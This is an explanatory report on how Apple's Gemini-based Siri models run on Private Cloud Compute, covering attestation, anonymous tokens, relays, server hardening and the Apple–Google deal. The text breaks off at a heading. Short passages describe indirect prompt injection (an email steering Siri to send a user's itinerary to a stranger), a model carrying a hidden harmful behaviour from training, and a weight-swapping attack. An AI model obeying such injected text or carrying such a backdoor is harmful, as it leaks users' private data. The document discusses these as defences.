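# Gemini-based models for Siri on Apple's Private Cloud Compute

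## Why a private assistant needs servers, and why servers are hard to trust

Since September 2026, Apple's voice assistant, Siri, has run on AI models that Apple built with Google, using the technology behind Google's Gemini models. The smaller models run on the user's device. Bigger ones run on servers in Apple's data centers, and the biggest runs on Nvidia chips in Google's data centers. Apple promises that all of these servers use a request only to answer it and keep nothing afterwards, and that nobody, including Apple and Google, can read the request.

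Apple calls this server system Private Cloud Compute (PCC). It dates from 2024, when every machine in it belonged to Apple.

### The Siri that Apple promised in 2024

Apple put Siri on the iPhone in 2011, and for most of the years since, people have used it for short commands such as calling someone or setting a timer. In October 2024, Apple began releasing Apple Intelligence, a wider set of AI features that includes tools to rewrite text, summarize notifications and clean up photos. These features use the Apple Foundation Models (AFM), which are mostly large language models. Such models learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, which enables them to answer questions and follow instructions.

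Gemini is the name of both Google's family of such models and its chatbot app. The rebuilt Siri, which Apple calls Siri AI, is not that app. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, told reporters that Apple uses none of the models Google deploys to its customers, as Miller reported in *Craig Federighi details Apple’s collaboration with Google for Siri AI* (2026).

The rebuilt Siri arrived late. At its developer conference in June 2024, Apple described an assistant that could draw on the user's own messages and emails to answer questions such as "When is Mom's flight landing?" Daring Fireball's *Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features* (2025) explains why this is hard. Siri has to find the flight in the user's mail or texts, pick Mom's current trip rather than an earlier one, and look up the flight's live status. It has to get this right every time, because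 somebody may be about to drive to the airport.

Apple advertised these features with the iPhone 16 in September 2024. In March 2025 it conceded that they would take "longer than we thought".

Federighi gave the fullest explanation in an interview that June (Ulanoff, 2025, *This is what really happened with Siri and Apple Intelligence*). Apple had a first version of the software working before the 2024 conference and expected to ship it by December, or by spring at the latest. Months of further work did not make it reliable enough, so Apple moved to a second, more thorough architecture. Federighi stressed that this was not a fresh start, since the first version made up about half of the second. A year later Mike Rockwell, by then in charge of Siri, said that Apple had torn Siri to the ground and rebuilt it (Christoffel, 2026, *Apple explains why Siri’s major iOS 27 overhaul took so long*).

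Federighi had blamed the architecture, not the models, but in a joint statement that Google (2026) published in January, Apple called Google's technology the most capable foundation for its own models. The two accounts don't fit easily together, though the plan may have changed in between.

The delay also led buyers to sue Apple over its advertising, and Apple agreed to pay $250 million to settle (Fortune, 2026). In July 2026, a judge approved the settlement, which could pay owners up to $95 per device (Miller, 2026, *Apple Siri settlement*). Apple lists September 14 as the public release date for Siri AI.

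### Why the phone is not enough

Inference means running a trained model. Training happens beforehand, on far larger machines, and produces a file of billions of numbers, known as parameters or weights. The inference software combines these numbers with the user's words to work out each next word of the answer. Because the software needs the numbers for every word, they normally have to be in working memory, where the processor can reach them quickly, and a phone has little of that memory.

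Apple says its two current on-device models have 3 billion and 20 billion parameters. To fit the larger one, the device keeps the whole model in flash storage, where it also keeps photos, and loads only 1 to 4 billion parameters into memory for each request. Flash is too slow for the device to swap parameters in and out at every word, so the model selects them when it first processes the prompt and reselects only occasionally.

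The server models are much larger than those that run on Apple's devices. The largest reportedly derives from a special version of Gemini, with about 1.2 trillion parameters, that Google licensed to Apple. *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence* (Sullivan, 2026) attributes the figure to Bloomberg. Even heavily compressed, at half a byte per parameter, a model with 1.2 trillion parameters takes up 600 gigabytes. By comparison, Apple's 20-billion-parameter model needs an iPad or Mac with at least 12 gigabytes of memory.

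The comparison is rough, because Apple's overview gives no sizes for the server models, and a model derived from a very large one may be much smaller. But it would have to shrink to a fiftieth of the size just to fit in the memory of those iPads and Macs, with no room left for anything else. Battery power is another constraint, and the security firm Trail of Bits judged in *PCC* (2024) that large language models of the kind Apple wanted to offload are too demanding to be practical on a battery-powered device.

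### Why the server has to read the request

To answer the question about Mom's flight, the phone searches its own index of mail and messages, which according to Apple (2026) works entirely on the device, and finds the airline's confirmation. If the phone then sends the question to a server with the relevant lines of the email, the request contains a name, a flight number, and quite possibly a booking reference.

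Encryption protects all this data on its way to the server, so anyone who intercepts it can't read it. But the model has to work on the actual words, so the server has to decrypt them. Apple's messaging service, iMessage, avoids this problem with end-to-end encryption, in which the servers only carry encrypted messages between people and only the sender and the recipient hold the keys. Apple's 2024 design description, *Private Cloud Compute*, acknowledges that end-to-end encryption protects privacy partly by preventing the service from computing on the data. An assistant's server can't work that way, because its job is to compute on the data.

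In theory, homomorphic encryption avoids this problem by letting a computer calculate on encrypted data and return an encrypted answer that only the user can decrypt. Trail of Bits found in 2024 that the technique did not scale to large language models, and concluded that Apple needed the data unencrypted.

Once a readable request sits on a machine, its safety depends on that machine's software and on the people who run it. Most of the failures that Apple's engineers describe need no villain:

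- A new version of the service adds some routine logging, and the log happens to capture what users typed.
- Someone troubleshoots a load balancer, the machine that spreads traffic across servers and often strips off the encryption, and it saves thousands of requests wholesale.
- An administrator backs up a failing server during an outage and copies user data along with everything else.

Criminals also try to steal that administrator's password. Outsiders generally can't detect any of this. Users of an ordinary cloud service have little to rely on beyond its privacy policy. A phone is easier to trust because its owner controls it and researchers can examine its hardware and software.

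Even a perfectly sealed server would not prevent indirect prompt injection, in which a model treats text from an email or a web page as a command. This can happen because that text reaches the model in the same stream as the user's instructions. As Sullivan notes, encryption cannot stop an assistant from misusing access it already has. A stranger's email could in principle get Siri to send Mom's itinerary to the stranger, even if every server worked exactly as Apple promised.

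### Depending on a model and depending on a host

"Google powers Siri" can mean at least three things, and they have very different consequences for the flight question.

1. **Google helps to design and train the model.** Training is over before the user asks anything. Google's methods affect how good the answer is, and Apple may well need Google again for the next generation of models. But helping to train a model gives Google no view of what people later ask it. Google would see the question only if Apple fed users' requests back into training, and Apple says that it does not train on users' private data or interactions.
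2. **Apple runs a model file that came wholly or partly from Google.** The file is a mass of numbers. It does nothing until inference software loads it, and it cannot open a connection to its maker. If Apple's software runs the file on Apple's machine, the flight question goes to Apple's machine and no further.
3. **Google runs the computers.** Now the question sits, in readable form, in the memory of a machine in Google's building. On an ordinary cloud server, whoever controls the machine may be able to copy what is in its memory.

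A model that can use tools could still leak data if training had left a hidden harmful behavior in it, because it can prompt the software around it to send an email or fetch a web page. The leak would have to pass through Apple's software, though, and Apple decides which tools the model gets.

Nvidia makes the chips for the largest model but does not operate the servers, so it does not see the flight question in normal operation. A flaw in its chips could still expose the question to someone else.

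Before Siri passes a question to ChatGPT, it asks the user. The question then goes to OpenAI, which trained the model, holds the model file and runs the service. By contrast, Google helped build AFM 3 Cloud, the standard server model of the current generation, but Apple supplies the machines it runs on. For AFM 3 Cloud Pro, the most capable model, Google is also the host.

Apple evidently thinks users should know who hosts the servers. It has added a prompt to iOS 26 and iOS 27 that asks permission before sending data to Google's servers, according to *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* (Christoffel, 2026).

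### How a phone can check a server before sending anything

A server's own report of what software it runs is useless as evidence, because modified software can send the same report as the original. Reliable evidence has to come from something the software cannot alter.

Remote attestation uses the server's hardware to give the phone evidence of what software the server is running. As the server starts up, it computes a cryptographic hash of each piece of software it loads. A hash is a short string that changes completely if even one character of the software does. A security chip signs the hashes with a secret key that never leaves the chip, and the phone checks the signature.

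A certificate can vouch for the chip, and another certificate can vouch for the first, but the chain has to end at a chip or key whose signature the phone accepts without further proof. This is called the root of trust. In Apple's own PCC servers, it is Apple's hardware, with the same kind of security chip that protects an iPhone. In another company's data center, it cannot be Apple's hardware alone. There, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* promises at least two roots of trust from independent vendors for any component that could leak user data. With only one root, anyone who extracted its secret key could sign false fingerprints that the phone would accept.

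A genuine fingerprint is useful only if the phone can check it against a list of approved software. Apple keeps this list in a public transparency log. The log is append-only, which means Apple can add entries but can't remove one without outsiders being able to tell. Apple also publishes the listed software so that researchers can inspect it for problems, such as code that saves people's questions.

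Suppose the approved software has the fingerprint 7c1e (real ones are much longer). Someone with access to a server adds one line that writes every incoming question to disk, and the fingerprint becomes b904. Before asking about Mom's flight, the phone checks the server's attestation. The chip has signed b904, because that is what the server loaded. A program on the phone, which Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* identifies as privatecloudcomputed, doesn't find b904 in the log. So the phone does not encrypt the question to that server's key, and the server gets nothing it can read.

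The intruder could not send the old 7c1e instead with a valid signature, as long as the chip works correctly. Apple could add b904 to the log, and phones would then accept it, but the entry would stay there permanently and anyone could inspect the software behind it. The log therefore makes it very hard for Apple to approve bad software in secret, though it cannot prevent the approval itself.

None of this stops a host from bypassing the approved software and reading the memory directly. Cloud companies usually run a customer's software inside a virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer that shares the physical one with others, and the host's own software can normally read its memory. Confidential computing prevents this by having the processor isolate the VM and encrypt its memory, so the host sees only scrambled data. A VM protected this way is called a confidential VM. Unlike homomorphic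 encryption, this method leaves data readable inside the VM while the processor works on it, which makes it practical for large models.

Confidential computing is not perfectly secure. In a side-channel attack, for example, an attacker infers secrets from indirect traces such as timing. Apple says it does not rely on confidential computing alone to stop such attacks.

The trusted computing base is everything that must behave correctly for the promise to hold: the chips, their built-in firmware, the operating systems and the inference software. On Google's machines, Apple counts every layer from the firmware up to the application code. That is the honest way to count, but it includes a lot of software, and attestation doesn't show whether the code is good. If an approved release contains a bug that leaks data, the chip will still sign the release's fingerprint, and the phone will find it in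 the log and send the question about Mom's flight as usual. Somebody has to read the code to find the bug. Florian Schaub, a privacy researcher at the University of Michigan, told Sullivan that consumers often lack the expertise to do this, and that Apple's openness is valuable because it lets researchers and regulators do it for them.

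## How Private Cloud Compute was built on Apple's own servers, 2024 to 2025

Apple announced PCC in June 2024 and opened it to outside researchers that October. In this first version, Apple designed nearly everything that PCC's privacy promise depended on: the chips, the servers, the servers' operating system, and the software on the phone that checks whether the servers can be trusted. Several of the protections would be hard to reproduce on another company's hardware.

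### The five requirements

In its June 2024 description, Apple set five requirements for the system, each addressing a way ordinary cloud services expose people's data.

| Requirement | What it means | What it is meant to stop | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stateless computation | A server uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps nothing afterwards | Logs, backups and debugging copies that someone later reads or steals | Deletion after each answer, and disk encryption keys that change at every restart |
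| Enforceable guarantees | Technology has to enforce the promises, with no reliance on policy or good behavior | Leaks through outside equipment, such as a load balancer that saves traffic | Encryption from the phone all the way to the server, and servers that run only approved code |
| No privileged runtime access | Apple's staff have no special way in, even during an outage | An administrator, or a criminal with an administrator's password, who copies data from a live server | No remote shell, no debugging tools, and no means of loading more software |
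| Non-targetability | Nobody can go after one chosen user without attacking the system broadly | A spy who has tampered with a few servers and steers one person's requests to them | Anonymous tokens, an outside relay, encryption to only a few servers, and hardware inspections |
| Verifiable transparency | Researchers can inspect the software and confirm that the live servers run it | A secret change to the software, including one made by Apple | The transparency log, published software, and phones that refuse unlisted servers |

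The "enforceable guarantees" rule applies to the rest of the list. Apple wanted to be able to constrain and analyze every component that a promise depends on. The load balancer, for example, never gets a key that would decrypt a request.

Apple designed non-targetability to protect against an attacker who can physically reach a server and is skilled enough to defeat some of the chip's protections and read data while the server is processing it. Apple doesn't claim to make this impossible, but it tries to ensure that such an attacker gets a random sample of users' requests rather than those of a chosen person, such as a particular journalist or minister. To get that person's requests, the attacker would have to compromise so much of the system that somebody would probably notice. In a traditional cloud service, by contrast, every application server may hold the password to the whole user database,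 so an attacker who breaks into one server can look up any user.

Apple listed verifiable transparency separately because a promise can be technically enforceable without anyone outside the company being in a position to confirm it.

### An email leaves the phone

Suppose the airline has sent a long email about changes to Mom's flight, and the user opens it and taps Summarize.

The device first decides whether it needs a server at all. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, tested this feature by feature on a Mac running macOS 15.4. Proofreading and rewriting stayed on the device, and so did the short previews that Mail shows automatically. Summaries that the user asks for went to PCC, along with suggested replies and requests to turn text into a list or table. (The paper also states that all of a user's emails go to a PCC node once Apple Intelligence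 is on. That doesn't fit its own result for the previews.)

The system makes this choice without telling the user, and Dittmar and colleagues found no setting that would keep everything on the device. According to Apple's Mac instructions, users can go to the privacy settings to produce a report of the requests that their computer sent to PCC in the last 15 minutes or the last seven days.

For the airline's email, the device builds a request containing the prompt, the name of the model and some settings for it. The device needs permission to use the service before it can send the request.

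### Permission without a name

Apple pays to run PCC but doesn't charge for it, so it has to keep out unauthorized users and limit heavy use. It does both with two kinds of digital token rather than an ordinary account login, which would also work but would attach a name to every request.

The device gets the first kind, a Token Granting Token (TGT), from Apple's PCC Identity Service after proving that it is a genuine Apple device that may use Apple Intelligence. Apple issues TGTs per user and per device. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Too Private to Tell* that a TGT stays valid for at least several days.

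The device then presents the TGT to a separate Token Granting Service and receives a batch of One-Time Tokens (OTTs). It is supposed to use one OTT for each request. The Mac that Zhou and colleagues studied tried to keep about 50 OTTs on hand, and these expired after roughly 12 hours. Neither TGTs nor OTTs carry an expiry date. A token stops working when its signing key does, so all tokens signed with the same key expire together.

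Apple also controls usage during this second exchange. The Token Granting Service can block a suspicious TGT, and it limits how many OTTs each TGT can fetch. Zhou and colleagues estimated the daily allowance at several million language-model tokens, the word fragments these models process. Anyone who exceeds it has to wait about a day for new OTTs.

The device uses a different OTT for each request. Zhou and colleagues suspect that if it openly showed the TGT every time instead, the TGT would itself become an identifier. Apple might not know whose token it was, but it could see that the same unnamed person had sent a hundred requests in a day.

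Both tokens follow Privacy Pass, a scheme that lets people prove they are entitled to something without identifying themselves. *Privacy Pass Authentication* (2023), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, calls such tokens "unlinkable authenticators". Blind signatures make them unlinkable.

### How a blind signature works

Suppose a visitor puts a slip of paper in an envelope lined with carbon paper and seals it. A clerk checks the visitor's ID and signs the outside of the envelope, and the carbon copies the signature onto the slip. Later the visitor takes the slip out and hands it in. The clerk recognizes his signature but has never seen the slip, so he can't tell which visitor brought it.

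The mathematical version uses RSA, a standard method for digital signatures. Apple publishes two numbers, *n* and *e*, and keeps a third, *d*, secret. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by *n*. Apple signs a number *m* by computing *m*ᵈ, and anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power *e*, which gives *m* back.

To get a signature on *m* without revealing *m* to Apple, the device picks a random number *r* and sends *m* × *r*ᵉ. Apple raises this to the power *d*. Raising to the power *d* undoes raising to the power *e*, so the result is *m*ᵈ × *r*. The device divides by *r* to get *m*ᵈ, which is a normal signature on *m*.

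With toy values, let *n* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7. The phone chooses 5 as its token and 2 as its random number:

1. The phone computes 5 × 2³ = 40. The remainder after division by 33 is 7, so it sends 7.
2. Apple computes 7⁷, which leaves a remainder of 28, and returns 28.
3. The phone divides 28 by 2 and gets 14.
4. Later the phone presents the token 5 with the signature 14. Apple computes 14³, gets a remainder of 5, and accepts the token.

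When it signed, Apple saw only 7 and 28. It can't work back from the 7 to the 5, because a phone that had chosen 13 as its token and 4 as its random number would also have sent 7. Real tokens work the same way, but with numbers hundreds of digits long and extra steps that make forgery harder.

This prevents Apple from using the signatures alone to link a TGT to the device that requested it, or an OTT to the TGT used to obtain it. It doesn't prevent token theft or careless checking, and in 2026 researchers found weaknesses in how Apple's devices stored the tokens and how its servers checked them.

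### Choosing servers and sealing the request

The device sends everything except its communication with the Identity Service through a relay run by another company, so that its IP address doesn't arrive with each token. An IP address often points to a particular household or office, so blind signatures would achieve little without the relay. Zhou and colleagues name Cloudflare and Fastly among the relay operators.

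The relay uses a variant of the Oblivious HTTP (OHTTP) protocol. The relay operator sees the device's IP address but can't decrypt the traffic, while Apple's servers can decrypt their part of the traffic but don't see the IP address. As Dittmar and colleagues point out, this protects the user only as long as Apple and the relay operator don't share the addresses with each other.

The device requests servers from Apple's load balancer through the relay, and the load balancer returns a small set of PCC nodes that are likely to be free. The load balancer receives enough information about the request to find nodes with the right model, but none about who sent it, so it can't assign compromised nodes to a chosen person.

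The device then checks that each node has a certificate showing that it passed Apple's hardware inspection, and an attestation whose software fingerprint appears in the transparency log. If the device finds a mismatch, it doesn't send the request and shows an alert. Apple's support page says the alert probably means an outage or a connection problem but could, "in very rare circumstances", mean an attack on PCC. People who have seen the alert during a few outages may well learn to ignore it, but the protection doesn't depend on their reaction because the device has already withheld the request.

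If the checks succeed, the device encrypts the request, then encrypts the request's key separately for each approved node, so only those few nodes can read the request. This limits what an attacker can read by compromising a node. If PCC had 1,000 nodes and each device chose 20 (both figures are invented), an attacker who had completely taken over one node could decrypt about 2 percent of requests, and couldn't choose whose.

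An attacker who also controlled the load balancer could make it offer the bad node far more often. To address this, Apple says the selection of nodes is "statistically auditable", which presumably means that a node offered suspiciously often would stand out in the data. This defense is weaker than the others because it can only detect such an attack, and only if somebody checks the data.

The package has two layers. The inner layer holds the email, the instruction to summarize it and the TGT, and only the chosen nodes can decrypt it. The outer layer holds one OTT and the routing information. The package goes through the relay to the PCC gateway, an Apple server that opens the outer layer, checks the signature on the OTT, records the token as used and forwards the rest.

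### The answer and the deletion

The node decrypts the inner layer, and the model summarizes the email. The email may come from anyone, including an attacker who crafted it to exploit a bug in the software that first handles incoming requests. That software has its own area of memory, which limits what the attacker could reach.

A demanding request may need several nodes. The phone can't inspect each one, so the first node checks the others' attestations on the phone's behalf. Apple calls this transitive trust, according to ConductAtlas's copy of the table of contents from Apple's security guide.

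Once the node has sent the summary back, the inference software deletes the request's data. Apple also planned for bugs in that deletion. The node periodically recycles the memory that handles user data, which limits how long leftover data can remain there. Any data written to disk becomes unreadable at the next restart, because the node's security chip creates new random encryption keys each time and doesn't save the old ones.

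Until that restart, the promise depends on the software working correctly. Dittmar and colleagues note that no cryptographic protocol can force a node to delete a request. Encryption determines which machine can read the email, but only that machine's code can delete it. By 2026 "stateless" also needed a small qualification, because the contents list that ConductAtlas copied includes an agent for longer conversations that keeps a limited amount of information between requests.

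The table below follows the email through the whole process. Apple also runs the gateway and the nodes, so the "Apple" column covers only its staff and its other services.

| Step | Apple | Relay operator | Gateway | Node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The device gets a TGT | The device's proof of eligibility, its IP address and a blinded token | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| The device exchanges the TGT for OTTs | The TGT and blinded OTTs, but no IP address | The IP address and encrypted traffic | Nothing | Nothing |
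| The device asks for nodes | Routing information, such as the model it needs | The IP address and encrypted traffic | At most the same routing information | Nothing about the email |
| The device sends the request | Routing information | The IP address and an encrypted package | One OTT, routing information and the encrypted request | The encrypted request |
| The node writes the summary | Nothing readable | Nothing | Nothing readable | The email, the instruction and the TGT, but no IP address |
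| The summary returns | Approximate size, the feature used and the time taken | The IP address and encrypted traffic | Encrypted traffic | The summary, until deletion |

Apple's entry in the last row comes from its September 2026 privacy page, which says the company may collect these figures but doesn't link them to the user's account.

The node is the only machine in the table that can read the email. The tokens and the relay don't hide its contents from the node, including Mom's full name and booking reference if the email gives them. The node also receives the same TGT with every request until that token expires, so a node that secretly kept records could recognize a returning device. Privacy therefore depends on what the node can do with the data while it has it.

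### Inside a node

A PCC node is a server with Apple's own chips and a cut-down operating system derived from iOS and macOS. Its security processor, the Secure Enclave, holds the keys that decrypt requests. Apple says nobody can copy or extract the keys.

When the node starts, Secure Boot checks each piece of software before running it. From then on, the node runs only programs on a list that Apple has signed and approved for that machine. The Secure Enclave loads this list, and nothing can change it while the node is running. Apple also blocked just-in-time compilation, in which a program generates new code as it runs, because an attacker could use it to get around the list.

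Apple distributes the applications for its nodes in bundles called cryptexes, which are sealed so that the node can detect any change to their contents. The model files have similar protection. Without it, a node with trustworthy code could still do harm if somebody had replaced its model. Trail of Bits had built an attack, Sleepy Pickles, that swaps a model's weights for different ones as the software loads them.

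Administrators normally manage a server through a remote shell, a program that lets them type commands from elsewhere. PCC nodes have no remote shell or the usual debugging tools, so an administrator can't run a command to back up a failing server during an outage. Before a node handles any user data, it also enters what Apple calls Restricted Execution Mode, in which only processes with a predefined policy can run.

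Apple still needs to know whether its servers are working. The nodes have no general-purpose logging system, so an engineer can't add a line of code that records whatever data passes through. The nodes send out only logs and measurements whose format Apple has specified and reviewed in advance, and a program called splunkloggingd filters these before they leave the node. A reviewer could still approve a field that reveals too much, which is one reason outsiders need to be able to read this code.

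Apple wrote the inference control software in Swift, a programming language that prevents many of the memory errors attackers exploit. Apple also limits each program to the files and functions it needs, so an attacker who takes over one program doesn't automatically control the whole node.

None of this encrypts the email while the model is processing it. *Apple’s Private Cloud Compute vs. Confidential Computing* (2025), by the security company Edera, stresses this difference from confidential computing, which shields data from the machine's owner. Apple owned the PCC servers and wrote their software, and it protected the data from its own staff by giving them no way to access it. Edera concluded that others would find PCC hard to replicate without Apple's control over the hardware supply chain, the servers and the users' devices. Apple lost part of that control in 2026, when it extended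 PCC to Google Cloud.

### Inspecting the hardware

Secure software offers little protection if someone has tampered with the hardware, for example by soldering an extra chip onto the board. During manufacture, Apple records each server's components and photographs them at high resolution, then seals the case and activates a switch that detects tampering. The servers are inspected again when they reach the data center. Several Apple teams compare data from independent sources, and an outside observer watches the process. In October 2025, Apple began shipping servers for PCC from a new factory in Houston, Tom's Hardware reported.

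A node gets the certificate that phones look for only after these checks. According to the audit report that Apple (2026) published in June, the company issues certificates in formal sessions called ceremonies, some of which cover thousands of nodes. Members of three separate teams have to take part, so that no team can approve a node on its own. They use software that runs five checks on every node, and a node that fails any of them gets no certificate. The software also compares what each node is running with the transparency log and looks for certificates issued outside a ceremony.

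An outside accounting firm examined these controls for the year to April 2026 and found them effective. The audit is useful evidence because researchers can't inspect the servers in Apple's data centers themselves. It covers how Apple prepares and certifies the servers, but the auditor gave no opinion on the AI services that run on them. Under the report's terms, only Apple, its enterprise customers and members of its Security Research Device Program may rely on it, which excludes nearly all Siri users.

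The audit report also shows that PCC runs both in Apple's data centers and in rented space in facilities around the world, where Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC are responsible for physical security. The auditor did not test these companies' work, but Apple reviews their audit reports once a year. PCC therefore already relied on other companies to control physical access to some of its servers. This is still quite different from running a model on Google's computers, because the machines are Apple's.

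### What Apple published for inspection

Apple promised to publish the software image (the complete compiled software, ready to run) of every PCC release that handles real requests. It included the Secure Enclave's firmware and the bootloader unencrypted, which it had not done for any earlier platform.

Apple gave itself up to 90 days after a release enters the log to publish the image, or less if the relevant software updates come out sooner. Phones accept a release as soon as it is in the log, so in the worst case a faulty release could process people's emails for almost three months before any outsider could examine it. The log would still contain evidence of which release it was.

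In October 2024, after giving auditors and selected researchers early access, Apple opened its research tools to everyone. The main one is the Virtual Research Environment, which runs the node software in a virtual machine on an ordinary Mac with an Apple chip and at least 16 gigabytes of memory. Researchers can use it to:

- download any published release and check that the transparency log is consistent
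- start the release and send it requests
- change the software and watch what happens

A researcher who suspected that the node kept emails could send it one and then search the virtual machine for traces. The environment is close to a real node, but Apple had to adapt the startup process and the core of the operating system, the Secure Enclave is simulated, and the models are demonstration models. Researchers can therefore learn a lot about the software from a successful test, but very little about the physical server.

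Apple also published the source code for some of the parts that matter most for security. Apple named four of them in its announcement: the part that creates and checks attestations, the part that runs on the user's device and refuses nodes that are not in the log, the filter for outgoing logs, and the research tools. The published code also includes CloudBoard, a program on the nodes that checks the TGT in each request. Zhou and colleagues relied on this code in their study of the tokens. A license restricts how people may use the code.

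To encourage people to look for flaws in PCC, Apple extended its bug bounty program to cover it. It offered up to $1 million for an attack on request data that remotely ran arbitrary code with arbitrary privileges. Accessing users' requests from outside the trusted part of the system could earn $250,000, or $150,000 if the attacker needed a privileged position on the network. Finding a way to run code that the attestation didn't cover could earn up to $100,000, and finding an accidental leak caused by a configuration mistake could earn up to $50,000. Apple described these rewards as comparable to those for iOS.

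### What Apple left out

Apple kept most of the source code private. For those parts, researchers have to work from the compiled images, which contain instructions for a computer and are slow and difficult for people to read. Dittmar and colleagues add that Apple removed the symbols, the names programmers give to functions, which would help a reader understand the code.

Apple didn't provide reproducible builds either. With a reproducible build, anyone can compile the published source code and get a file that matches the company's distributed version bit for bit. Without one, a researcher can read the source of the log filter and find it harmless, but has no simple way to prove that the filter on Apple's servers came from that source. The fingerprint in the log identifies the compiled software, so researchers ultimately have to study the compiled software.

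The same gap affects the phone. The scheme depends on the phone sending data only to servers in the log, and Apple writes the software that enforces this. Apple published that software's source code too, but Dittmar and colleagues still had to reverse-engineer the compiled version to check whether real devices followed the published protocol. If an update made phones accept unlisted servers without disclosure, the log would no longer protect anyone who installed it, and researchers would have to find the change in the compiled code.

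## From reports of a deal to the joint statement and its gaps, 2025 to early June 2026

When Apple admitted in March 2025 that the new Siri would be late, it was still building the assistant on its own models. Over the following year it looked for a stronger model outside the company. Most of what is known about that search comes from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg and The Information, a technology news site. Apple and Google published two short paragraphs in January 2026 and very little else until June.

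### The search for a supplier

On June 30, 2025, Bloomberg's *Apple Weighs Using Outside AI to Power Siri in Major Shift* (2025) first reported that Apple was considering a model from Anthropic or OpenAI. Apple had asked both companies to train versions that it could test on its own cloud, which Engadget's *Apple may power Siri with Anthropic or OpenAI models amid AI struggles* (2025) identified as PCC. Apple was then leaning toward Anthropic, according to SiliconANGLE's *Apple reportedly considering using tech from OpenAI or Anthropic* (2025).

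Google's name came up about two months later. Apple and Google had already come close to a smaller deal in 2024, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in 9to5Mac's *Apple nears $1 billion Google deal for custom Gemini model*. Under that deal, Gemini would have answered general-knowledge questions for Siri, much as ChatGPT does.

By early November 2025, Bloomberg was reporting that Google had beaten Anthropic more on price than on the quality of its model. Anthropic would have cost $1.5 billion a year, according to a CNET article quoted in APH Networks' *Apple to Reportedly Pay Google $1 Billion a Year* (2025). Apple later said publicly that it chose Google's technology because it was the most capable. Both explanations could be true if Apple thought the models were close in quality, but only Apple's is on the record.

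*Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* (2026), a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI made a "conscious decision" not to supply Apple, because it wanted to build its own devices with Jony Ive, Apple's former design chief. Neither Apple nor OpenAI has given outsiders a way to check this.

### The reported fee and model size

On November 5, Bloomberg's *Apple Nears Deal to Pay Google $1 Billion a Year* (2025) reported that Apple was close to a deal to pay about $1 billion a year for a model with 1.2 trillion parameters. 9to5Mac reported that the server model Apple was using at the time had 150 billion parameters, an eighth as many, so it would need about an eighth of the memory. The larger model would be harder to host, though not necessarily better.

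Several other claims came with these numbers. By June 2026, Apple and Google had confirmed only some of them:

| Reported in November 2025 | Position in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Google would supply the technology for the new Siri | Confirmed on January 12, 2026 |
| Apple would pay about $1 billion a year | Not confirmed; both companies kept the terms private |
| The model had 1.2 trillion parameters | Not confirmed |
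| Gemini would summarize information and plan complex tasks, while Apple's own models kept some other jobs | Not confirmed in this form; Apple announced a whole family of models built with Google |
| The model would run on Apple's own servers | True of some server models, but the most capable one runs in Google's data centers |
| Apple was building a model with 1 trillion parameters and hoped to replace Gemini with it | Not confirmed |

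The fee is modest for these two companies. AppleInsider (2026) compared the reported price of Gemini with the up to $20 billion a year that Google reportedly pays Apple to be the iPhone's default search engine. If both figures are right, Apple was paying back a twentieth of what it received. The main difficulty in replacing Google would be getting an equally good model, rather than paying for it.

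### The joint statement, clause by clause

The companies confirmed the deal on January 12, 2026. Daring Fireball's *Apple, Rather Quietly and With No Details, Announces Partnership With Google* describes how little ceremony there was. Apple gave a statement to CNBC, Google posted a slightly longer but still brief joint version on X, and Apple declined to discuss the terms.

Apple and Google called the deal a "multi-year collaboration" but didn't disclose its length or price. DeepLearning.AI, citing the Financial Times, reported that they had structured it as a cloud-computing contract rather than a license. That structure suggests, but doesn't establish, that Google would handle users' requests. A cloud contract normally pays for computers, while a license may only give permission to use a model file, but the computers could be for training a model instead of answering requests.

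The joint statement said the next generation of Apple Foundation Models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". "Based on" could cover anything from Gemini under a new name to a new model trained on Gemini's answers. John Gruber, who writes Daring Fireball, noticed that Google's technology was to be the "foundation" for the Apple *Foundation* Models, and concluded that Apple's models had lacked a real foundation. His criticism is fair, but it doesn't clarify how much of the new models would be Gemini.

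The phrase "cloud technology" mattered most for privacy. It could have meant the computers that train the models, the computers that run them, or both. Apple's disclosures in June showed that it meant both: Apple had trained the models on cloud TPUs (tensor processing units, Google's own AI chips) and was running the largest one in Google Cloud.

These models would "help power" future Apple Intelligence features, including a more personalized Siri that year. The word "help" left Apple free to use other models too.

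In the joint statement, Apple and Google said that Apple Intelligence "will continue to run on Apple devices and Private Cloud Compute", which most readers took as the privacy promise. The word "continue" suggests that nothing changes, but the companies didn't specify who would own the Private Cloud Compute machines or where they would be located.

Pixel Envy's *New Version of Siri May Run on Google Servers* found another gap. The sentence covers Apple Intelligence, but in Apple's odd product structure, Siri has Apple Intelligence features without being part of Apple Intelligence. On a strict reading, Apple could have moved Siri elsewhere without breaking its word. Apple did not use this loophole, and its June overview placed all the new models, including those behind Siri, on devices or on PCC.

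The statement ends with a reference to Apple's "industry-leading privacy standards". Neither company explained what those standards would require of Google. The statement doesn't mention user data.

### Three arrangements that would fit the statement

In January, an informed reader could have imagined at least three systems that made every sentence true.

1. **Gemini itself on Apple's servers.** Google adapts a large Gemini model and hands over the file, and Apple runs it on PCC. This is what Bloomberg had described in November.
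2. **Apple models trained with Gemini.** Apple uses Gemini, and perhaps Google's training computers, to make new models of its own. They too would run on Apple's machines.
3. **Google's servers, counted as Private Cloud Compute.** Apple extends PCC's rules to machines in Google's data centers and goes on using the name. Of the three, only this one would put users' questions on Google's machines.

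Apple used more than one option across the model family. The second is closest to AFM 3 Cloud, the standard server model, and the third describes where AFM 3 Cloud Pro, the most capable model, runs.

The third was the hardest to predict. In January, the only definition of Private Cloud Compute (PCC) that Apple had published described a system built with custom Apple silicon, so readers had good reason to take the term to mean Apple's servers. Google's servers could count only if Apple widened the definition. Apple did this on June 8, when it announced that it was extending PCC's privacy commitments to third-party data centers "for the first time".

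### What the companies then said about user data

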